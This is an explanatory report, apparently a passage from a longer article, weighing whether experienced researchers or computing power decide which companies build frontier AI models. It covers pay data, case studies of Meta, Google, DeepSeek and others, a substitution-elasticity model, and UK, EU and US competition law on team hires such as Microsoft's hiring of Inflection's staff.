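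To estimate staff costs, the researchers multiplied the number of contributors listed for each model by the time spent on the model, the share of their working hours they gave it, and their pay. For most models they assumed a typical share of 20%, and they used a median pay of $330,000 a year. On those assumptions, 300 contributors over one year would equal 60 full-time staff and cost about $20 million. The results are therefore sensitive to guesses about how much each person worked on the model, and the researchers warn that the pay figure may be inaccurate for young companies such as the early OpenAI.

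Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* gives more recent, company-wide data for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu. The Chinese figures come from listing documents, while Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain. The table shows each kind of cost as a share of the company's total.

| Cost | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
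|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | At most 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The 2024 estimate left out the cost of serving users and running a business, so these shares aren't directly comparable with it. Counting only staff and research compute brings the two closer. Staff then make up 25% of the total at MiniMax and 28% at Zhipu, just below the 2024 estimate's range, even though these figures include employees who do no research. For Anthropic, the share could be as high as 41%.

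Staff costs have probably fallen since then as a share of Anthropic's spending. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on staff, so staff made up about 15% of the total for the two. Its average employee cost nearly four times as much as Cottier and colleagues had assumed for a researcher, but its compute spending had grown even faster.

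When salaries are a small share of a company's costs, the company can afford high pay but doesn't necessarily have to offer it. For example, an electricity company spends far more on equipment than on staff, yet it has no reason to pay its control-room operators millions of dollars as long as it can train others. Similarly, in Ng's comparison, Netflix can pay its 14,000 employees above the market rate because it spends $18 billion a year on content, but that doesn't show its employees are especially rare.

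### What else the money buys

An employer may gain from a hire because it hurts a rival. Seerning argues that companies base their offers on how much damage it would do if a competitor hired the person instead. An employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and tried to recruit them all. If they wouldn't come, it encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help them find investors, since their departure would still weaken the competitor.

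This motive can push pay above the value a person adds to the new employer. But it makes sense only if the rival can't easily replace whoever leaves, so such pay is still evidence of scarcity, at least in the short run. Hiring away one of ByteDance's duplicate teams, for example, would achieve much less.

A company may also be paying for what a recruit has learned elsewhere. Someone who has seen the results of a rival's expensive training experiments can save a new employer from repeating them. 36Kr calls this buying recipes, and reports that some candidates reveal details as early as the job interview. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from potential recruits.

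Knowledge of this kind is scarce in a different way from skill. A company needs to learn a recipe only once, so the second person it hires from the same team should be worth less than the first. The knowledge also loses value when somebody publishes it or a better method appears. If recipes explain much of the premium, pay should drop for people who have spent a year away from a frontier company, whereas it should hold up much better if judgement explains the premium. No public data on pay track individuals closely enough to test this.

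Stock makes pay figures even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times Google's inflation-adjusted average before it went public. Suppose a company gives an engineer $1 million of stock when investors value the company at $100 billion. If its value rises to $1 trillion and it issues no new shares, the stock is worth $10 million, though no employer decided the engineer was worth that much. A rival then has to offer more to hire the engineer away.

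The hope of such gains also attracts people. Axios reports that some researchers want stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits coming for the money. But these gains are uncertain until someone buys the shares. Seerning points out that in a team hire, ordinary employees' stock options may end up worthless.

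Axios reports that some researchers also fear AI systems will soon do more of their work and weaken their bargaining power, so they have reason to take the highest offer now. Someone who had expected to earn $2 million a year for ten years would need $5 million a year to make the same amount in four. This explains why researchers might ask for more or change jobs sooner, but employers still have to be willing to pay more. The evidence is anecdotal and comes partly from a financial adviser whose wealthy clients ask what would happen if their careers changed.

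Anthropic's accounts give the fear some basis. Neely (2026) notes in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that in April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs excluding stock. That measures how much Anthropic uses the model and doesn't show that the company needs fewer researchers. Epoch AI expects the best-paid researchers to gain from the change, because someone with good judgement could direct many AI systems and be worth even more to an employer.

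## Testing whether people or computing power decide who can build

High pay shows that companies want experienced engineers, but not whether hiring them is enough to build a frontier model. The company with the most chips might have built the best model anyway. Company histories offer a rough test, especially when the effects of talent and computing power can be partly separated. Meta rebuilt its team when it already had plenty of chips, Google lost famous researchers but kept its data centres, and DeepSeek had good researchers but far fewer chips than its American rivals.

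Comparing the results requires a common measure. The Intelligence Index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests into one score. The company replaces tests that become too easy for models, so scores from different versions of the index aren't directly comparable. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for example, scored 62 in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists its score as 37 on the harder version introduced in October.

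### Meta's second attempt

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which critics dismissed as a dud. Meta later admitted that some of Llama 4's published scores came from specialised versions it had never released, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so a lack of compute is unlikely to explain the failure.

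That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then ran the hiring campaign that produced the famous pay offers. Over nine months, the new team rebuilt Meta's training pipeline, including the model design and choice of data.

Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Some of that jump came from a method that was already public. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering, and in January 2025 DeepSeek had published a way to train such models.

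Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Independent test results were consistent with this. On a test of realistic office work, it scored 1,427, well below GPT-5.4's 1,676 but above the 1,320 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta also said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, they helped Meta as much as a tenfold increase in chips would have. But the rest of the field had also improved in the meantime. If, for example, a year of published progress would have cut the compute needed to a third anyway, the new team would deserve credit only for the remaining saving, a factor of just over three.

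Meta released three more versions by early September, which improved mostly at agentic tasks. On a test of banking tasks, the August version scored 35% and the strongest September version scored 52%, the best result of any model at the time. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026).

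The table compares Meta's scores with those of the leading model. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the September scores from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October launch scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). For the revised index, the leader's score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Meta's from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

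| Date | Meta's model | Meta's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| October 2026, at launch | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Late October and November 2026, revised index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 | 14 |

The last row covers the weaker of the two Wonder models on a different set of tests, so its much lower result isn't directly comparable with the rows above. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the revised index. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places on it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Meta's best model was probably at least eight points behind the leader. But Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests, which involves reading professional documents.

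Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the revised index is probably the better guide. By that measure, Meta had come close to the frontier but not quite reached it. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks the Wonder models higher, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly level with the best from OpenAI and Google. By either account, Meta recovered from an embarrassing failure in about 18 months.

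The new staff's contribution to the recovery is harder to measure, because the October results also reflect a great deal of new compute. Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses around a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Muse Spark is better evidence of the staff's value, because Meta described it as small by design and credited its gains to better methods.

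The recovery was also disorderly. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that repeated reorganisations left employees feeling whiplashed, and that some engineers had to move to data-collection work they found mind-numbing. By one count, Meta lost about as many research scientists in a year as it hired. Meta improved this much despite the turnover, so it probably didn't depend on keeping any one recruit.

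### Did departures delay Gemini?

In May 2026 Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it then missed three deadlines. In one week in June it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, and John Jumper. Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left in August. This looks like the reverse of Meta's recovery, with departures causing delays, but the timing alone doesn't show that the departures were the cause.

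The dates don't fit that explanation well. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. Three of the engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. A model due in June 2026 must have been well advanced before Shazeer left, and Jumper was best known for AlphaFold. Losing Shazeer might have made the July deadline harder to meet, but it can't explain a decision made a year earlier.

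The delays may have caused some of the departures, since employees cited frustration at being behind among their reasons. Some also described burnout after long periods of 60-hour weeks. Less famous engineers who left earlier could have mattered more than the well-known ones, but nobody has published data linking individual departures to work on Gemini's coding.

Google also had plenty of compute, including chips it designs itself. Its problem seems to have been what it chose to train its models to do, which more researchers or chips would not have fixed on their own. Google recovered quickly once it changed course. In August its strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese developer. By late October Gemini 4 Argon was sixth on the revised index. In Artificial Analysis' later *Comparison of Models*, Gemini 4 Carbon came directly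 after three versions of Claude Fable 5.2.

This recovery suggests that DeepMind still had enough good people. But Google had said by August that it was already training Gemini 4, so the people who left that summer had probably worked on it. Any harm from losing them might not show until a later generation of models.

### Keeping up with less compute

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing a lot with limited compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. It guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as many, on the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o with little extra computation. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 was 130 days behind o1 when it was released.

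DeepSeek did this with a largely home-grown team, according to the Hoover Institution's study of its researchers. But R1 is only weak evidence that talent can replace compute, because OpenAI had already shown that training models to reason would work, and DeepSeek didn't have to fund that discovery.

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Many open-weight developers have far less compute than the frontier companies, so the lag between the two groups is a rough measure of how far a shortage of compute sets developers back. Raschka measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

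Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a slightly longer lag, about four months. It cites Epoch AI's capabilities index and its own analysis of the length of tasks that models can complete.

Either figure is surprisingly short for companies with a tenth of the compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of $a$ each year, and that a leader has $G$ times as much compute as a follower. If the follower simply waits until it can afford to match today's leading model, the lag in years is

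$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln a}$$

With a tenfold compute gap and a threefold improvement each year, the follower is 2.1 years behind. A lag of 93 days would correspond to a compute gap of only 1.3 times. Followers must therefore be doing something besides waiting, such as copying methods or training on the leaders' outputs. They may also use a larger share of their compute for the final training run, where Epoch AI finds a smaller gap than in total compute. Raschka points out that the leaders may have had better models before releasing them, in which case the true lag is longer.

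How far Moonshot trails the leader also depends on the test. In July, its Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index. After Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the leader by 12 points, compared with 3 on the previous version. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, where the leader scored 63%, but it had the highest score of any model on a test of work in a computer terminal. A company with less compute can apparently match the leaders at some tasks but remain far behind at others.

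Still, more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the revised index, two points above Meta's Muse Wonder, although Meta has a far larger budget. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, but its Ergo model was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost three months further behind than Moonshot's. Ergo is the best open-weight model from any American company, but companies choose which models to release, so it may not be the best that Amazon can build.

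### New labs, and Apple

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from established companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the company spent heavily on chips from early on. By September 2026, its Grok 4.6 had the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. Epoch AI thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently when it trained the earlier Grok 3 and Grok 4. If so, xAI used more chips to make up for less efficient training methods, though it also had experienced people.

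Thinking Machines started in early 2025 with unusually experienced staff. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios. The Information later reported that she was returning to OpenAI. In November the company released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the revised index, a strong result for a model of its size. The company still has not matched the leaders. The departures may have slowed it, but it also had far less compute than OpenAI or Meta.

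Reflection AI, another start-up, has about 320 employees. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could identify only a small number of senior researchers there who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They include two co-founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from DeepMind. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October 2026. According to Lambert, Meta released the weights of a smarter model, Muse Spark Open, before Reflection had released Beam's.

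The American start-up Arcee is a better test of whether a team can learn pre-training as it goes. It had made its name by post-training other developers' models, for which 64 H100 chips were enough. In 2025 it trained its first model from scratch, with 4.5 billion parameters. It then trained three larger ones, ending in January 2026 with Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company said that before starting that run it "had never pretrained anything remotely like this". The effort took six months and cost $20 million, including salaries.

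Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing the design and picked methods that had worked for reputable developers. It adopted an optimiser called Muon partly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2. It left out two other promising techniques because, he said, too many new features at once would have made a failure hard to diagnose. The team practised first on two smaller models, each of which took more than a month on 512 chips. Another company, Datology, did much of the work on the data.

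Arcee's experience supports Hugging Face's claim that a small team can now reproduce well-documented work. Atkins said the big obstacle was finding enough compute, and securing the cluster took quite a while. Arcee learned to train a large model quickly, but its model did not lead the field. The company's target was a Chinese model from mid-2025, and an early version of Trinity Large scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Three months later, Muse Spark scored 89.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%.

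In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base the next generation of its own models on Google's Gemini. A shortage of people could explain the decision, since Apple could have afforded a large cluster and had lost senior AI staff, including Ruoming Pang. Axios reports that over 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, though many of them may never have trained models. But Apple may also have decided that paying to use a good model was cheaper than building one.

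### What the cases have in common

The table puts the cases side by side. Its descriptions of staff and compute are rough, because companies publish little about either.

| Company | Experienced staff | Compute | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Many, after the 2025 hiring | Very large | About 15 months from the start of hiring | At or just below the frontier, depending on the tests |
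| Google DeepMind | Many, despite departures | Very large | Several months of delays in 2026 | Fell behind in the summer, near the top again by autumn |
| xAI | Founders from leading companies | Very large | About three years from its founding | Level with OpenAI's leading model in September 2026 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Strong, mostly without experience abroad | Perhaps a tenth of what o1 used | 130 days behind | Matched an earlier closed model |
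| Thinking Machines | Very experienced, but four co-founders left | Far less than Meta's | Under two years from its founding | A small model that is strong for its size |
| Reflection | A small core from DeepMind | Far less than Meta's | First model in October 2026 | Behind Meta's open-weight model |
| Arcee | Experienced in post-training, new to large pre-training | One large cluster for a limited time | Six months | A useful model, well behind the frontier |
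| Apple | Lost senior staff | Could have afforded more | Chose an outside supplier in January 2026 | Relies on Google's models |

Every company in the table that reached the frontier had both experienced people and a huge amount of compute, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Money buys both, so companies that raise more tend to hire and build at the same time. Good researchers also choose employers partly for their compute, as several told Axios, so a large cluster attracts talent even if other employers pay the same. If a company doubled its chips and then recruited better staff because of them, someone comparing companies could credit the staff with results that the chips had made possible.

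Another problem is that successes are more likely to be noticed than failures. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded. If twenty other companies with equally good people and equally few chips had all failed, few observers would have heard of them. The same applies to large clusters that never produced a notable model.

Nobody has tried some combinations of people and computing power, such as giving a team of capable newcomers one of the world's largest clusters for a year to see what they could build. That experiment would show whether experience is necessary or only saves time, but few investors would want to fund it.

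### Can talent close a tenfold gap?

In 2023 CSET published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, who tended to rate talent above compute as a reason for their projects' success and as a priority for extra funding. The survey is useful as history but is poor evidence about frontier companies today, because most AI research doesn't involve a frontier model, and researchers whose experiments fit on a few chips have little reason to want many more.

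Epoch AI made the opposite case in April 2026. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asked whether companies with much less compute could catch up by having better ideas, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Each of these narrows the gap only if it benefits the follower more than the leader, since doubling the efficiency of both leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

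Better ideas seem unlikely to make up for a lack of compute. Testing an idea at large scale takes compute, and some methods save more compute the larger the model is. The leading companies can also pay more, so they probably employ the best people. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Still, a shortage of chips does force researchers to be economical, and DeepSeek has invented several widely used techniques.

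Developers can copy a rival's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers followed o1 with similar models within months. But even a company that learned all of a rival's methods on release day would need time to train a model with them. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight developers that publish their methods. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need.

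Distillation helps followers most. Epoch AI thinks it may cut the compute they need by several times. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Followers also don't need vast amounts of data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

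But distilled models lose a lot of ability when they are much smaller than the original. On a competition maths test, R1 scored 79.8%, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models can also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. A frontier company can stop rivals from distilling its best model by not releasing it.

If distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully catch up, though it says the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Kimi K3 ranked third three months later, which looked like a counterexample, but the gap is wider on the revised index, which fits Epoch AI's warning about distilled models.

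This argument is about the advantage one group of companies has over another. It assumes the leaders also have skilled people, so it doesn't show that such people are unimportant. If Anthropic lost everyone who could run a large training job, its compute would be much less useful.

### Substituting researchers for compute

Economists have a precise way to describe how well one input can replace another, called the elasticity of substitution and written $\sigma$. A common formula for research output $R$ from compute $K$ and researchers $L$ is

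$$R = \left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on compute. When $\sigma$ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When it is near zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, like a taxi firm that needs one driver for each car on the road. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $R = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

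Suppose a leading company has 100 units each of researchers and compute, weighted equally, and so produces 100 units of research. A rival has as many researchers but only 10 units of compute. The table shows how much research the rival can produce and how many researchers it would need to catch up.

| $\sigma$ | The rival's output | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 2.8 times as many |
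| 1 | 32 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18 | No number is enough |
| Near 0 | 10 | No number is enough |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the rival's output would stay below 20 even with an unlimited supply of researchers. Whether $\sigma$ is above or below one therefore matters a great deal to a new lab that can recruit well but can't get chips. An earlier model, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed that $\sigma$ was exactly one.

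In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) between compute and researchers in frontier AI research. The two are strong substitutes in their baseline model, but $\sigma$ is about zero in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other.

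To see how the same history can support both, consider how economists can infer $\sigma$ from a company's choices. If the company spends its money efficiently, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $w$ is a researcher's wage and $p$ is the price of a unit of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, the company buys more compute for each of them. The more strongly it responds, the higher $\sigma$ must be.

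If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responded by using 100 times as much per researcher, then $\sigma = \ln 100 / \ln 10 = 2$, and compute would look like a good substitute for people.

But suppose frontier models have also grown, so that a useful experiment now takes 100 times as much compute. Each researcher can run only as many experiments as before. An experiment costs ten times as much, because it uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. Measured in experiments, the company's mix of inputs didn't change even though the relative price changed a lot, so $\sigma$ is zero.

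The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If results from a small model reliably hold for a large one, a researcher can learn more from each chip as chips get cheaper, and the baseline is closer to the truth. If engineers have to test ideas near full size, the alternative is closer. The work on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 suggests that the answer depends on the problem. Data teams can learn a lot from tiny models, while some changes to the optimiser or to reinforcement learning fail only at large scale.

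A company trying to lead the field is probably closer to the alternative model, since nobody else has published results at the scale it needs. A follower can rely on published results and cheaper trials, so extra researchers may help it more. This would fit both Arcee's rapid progress and Epoch AI's doubts that companies with little compute can take the lead.

When $\sigma$ is low, whichever is scarcer, compute or people, limits the result. In early 2025, Meta had more chips than it could use well, so better staff and methods could help a lot. At MiniMax or Zhipu, another excellent researcher might mostly have to wait for chips. The scarcity of engineers can therefore be decisive for one company and almost irrelevant to another in the same year.

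The estimates also leave out differences in skill. In the formula, $L$ counts a head of pre-training and a new graduate equally unless someone adjusts for skill. Wages are an imperfect measure of it because so much of the pay is stock, whose value changes with the company's. Whitfill and Wu say that the lack of good data on wages and research compute limits their results. A later model of AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cites their work on compute for experiments but leaves a full account of that compute's role to future research.

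A company could get a better answer by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more colleagues, then comparing what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to estimate $\sigma$.

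## Judging the effect on competition

A newcomer that can pay for the chips may still be unable to compete if a few rivals employ nearly everyone who has led a large training run. But these people often change jobs, taking their know-how to a competitor or starting a new one.

Job changes spread knowledge much more easily than they spread teams. Suppose $n$ people at a company know a useful recipe, and each has a probability $p$ of moving to a particular rival in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them moves is

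$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 20 people and a probability of 2% each, the chance that at least one makes the move is 33% a year. With 100 people it is 87%. One person can carry the main points of a recipe, so even low turnover will spread it before long. But the chance that five particular people all make the same move in the same year is about 1 in 300 million if they decide independently. In practice they don't, and Axios points out that one or two key hires can attract others and that a major departure can set off more. Still, a company that wants a whole working team usually has to make a deal for it.

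### How Microsoft hired Inflection's team

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded the American company Inflection in 2022 to build a personal AI chatbot called Pi. The company was a serious contender. Less than a year before the deal, it raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of US states. Microsoft was already one of its investors and lenders.

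The fullest public account of what happened next is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), although the CMA removed most of the prices before publication. Microsoft first paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the loss of the staff, and the job offers depended on that agreement. It then made offers to the employees individually. Nearly all of them moved, including Suleyman, who became chief executive of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Simonyan, who became its chief scientist.

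Microsoft also paid a reported $650 million for a licence to Inflection's technology, so that the recruits could reuse what they had built. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. Microsoft extended Inflection's credit as well, and agreed that some of the recruits would give their old company technical support for a while.

Inflection never changed owners. It kept Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. By August 2024 it was planning to limit free use of Pi to save computing power.

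### Later team hires

Other large companies made similar deals, with differences in how much of the team they took and what they got besides people.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What else the larger company got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all staff | Non-exclusive licence |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed | Co-founders and part of the team | Licence |
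| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | Over $2 billion | Noam Shazeer and part of the team | Licence |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang | 49% of the company |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross and several executives | Non-exclusive licence |
| Nvidia and Essential AI, by June 2026 | Undisclosed | The team, including Ashish Vaswani | Undisclosed |

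Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the lower of the two prices for Groq, and the law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) gives the higher.

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were all developing models, so each deal took key people from a possible rival. With Scale AI, the concern is instead that Meta, which owns half the company, might learn about other developers from the training data they order. Groq designs chips for running trained models, so its deal matters here mainly because it has become the leading test of American law.

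A company that hires a team may not keep its members. Shazeer's later move to OpenAI spread his knowledge to another company, but it didn't reunite Character.AI's original team.

### When hiring counts as a merger

Merger control normally deals with companies buying other companies. Hiring is an ordinary part of business, so an authority that wants to review a team hire must first show that it was more than large-scale recruitment.

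Under British law, a merger takes place when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and it need not be a separate company. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished enterprises from "bare assets", which a buyer could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment on the market. The CMA therefore looks for some extra benefit that exists because the people and assets had already worked together, and for continuity, meaning that at least part of the old business carries on under its new owner. Fifty engineers from fifty employers would be bare assets, whereas fifty who had built a chatbot together, and who arrive with their plans and the right to reuse their code, can carry on almost where they left off.

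Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had freely accepted an individual offer that didn't depend on how many others accepted. The licence was meant to protect the recruits from lawsuits. Inflection still owned Pi and could do what it liked with it, while the recruits were working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

The CMA replied that the economic substance mattered more than the form of the contracts. The core of the team had moved after Microsoft paid for the waiver, whatever each employee had signed. AI models also go out of date quickly, so rights to an existing model are worth little without people who can develop the next one. The CMA found that the team had continued its work on consumer products inside Microsoft. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

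Microsoft's strongest argument was that Inflection kept control of its product, but the support agreement weakens that argument considerably, because Inflection needed its former employees to help their replacements. The CMA's reasoning leaves unclear how small a hire could count as a merger. The law sets no minimum size, so a company that recruits six people from one start-up can't be certain whether the hire counts.

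The deal also had to pass a size test. Inflection's British revenue was too low, so the CMA used shares of supply. The two businesses needed a combined share of at least 25% of some service in Britain, and the deal had to increase the buyer's share:

$$s_{M} + s_{I} \ge 25\%, \qquad s_{I} > 0$$

Here $s_M$ is Microsoft's share and $s_I$ is Inflection's. The CMA counted British web visits to chatbots in February 2024, and included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The combined share was between 60% and 70%, of which Inflection contributed at most five points. If the same team had gone to a company with 3% of visits, the total would have been no more than 8%, and the CMA would have had to find another service in which the two companies overlapped.

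The CMA found that it could review the deal, but cleared it in September 2024. Pi had a very small share of visits and, unlike many competitors, had failed to significantly increase or hold on to its users. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, but rivals didn't see this as much of a threat and could easily copy the features if users came to value them. Potential business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than those of established suppliers. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, so it could decide differently about a similar hire from a stronger start-up.

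The CMA assessed competition in chatbots and in foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many purposes. It didn't assess whether Microsoft had gained power over engineers as an employer.

### Europe's missing powers

The European Commission (2024) agreed that the deal was a merger, because it involved everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position to Microsoft. But the deal fell below the EU's size thresholds, so the Commission could review it only if member states referred it, and seven did. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a country can't refer a merger it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their referrals, and the Commission took no decision. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had been concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant,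 but it had no power over deals this small.

Germany came closer to applying merger control. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had until recently doubted that it could do so for this kind of hiring, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025). In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a de facto takeover. The price was above the €400 million at which Germany can review the purchase of a company with little revenue. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users.

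The UK, EU and German competition authorities all thought that hiring a team could be a merger, but only the UK's CMA was able to judge whether this one harmed competition. Tests that depend on current sales or users are a poor fit for AI labs, because a new lab may spend two years on its first model and have no users when a larger company hires its staff.

Some authorities may get around this by calling in small deals. Italy used a national power of this kind to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Goodwin reports that the court heard the case in March 2026 and is due to rule later in the year. According to PYMNTS, Olivier Guersent, then a senior EU competition official, argued that authorities should treat a workforce as an asset when they assess mergers.

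The Commission has also rewritten its merger guidance. Its April 2026 draft covered labour markets for the first time, so a merger could be considered harmful if it gave an employer enough power to lower wages, even if customers lost nothing. The draft also had an "innovation shield" for purchases of start-ups and small research companies, though the largest company in a market couldn't use it. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission has adopted the guidelines, including a version of the shield, for mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The guidelines can change how the Commission judges a team hire, but only if the hire comes before it for review.

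### The American investigation

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before they make large acquisitions of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses. Goodwin explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers doesn't fit these categories, so many team hires need no filing. Whether the combination could ever count as buying "assets" is unsettled. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has raised this question, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

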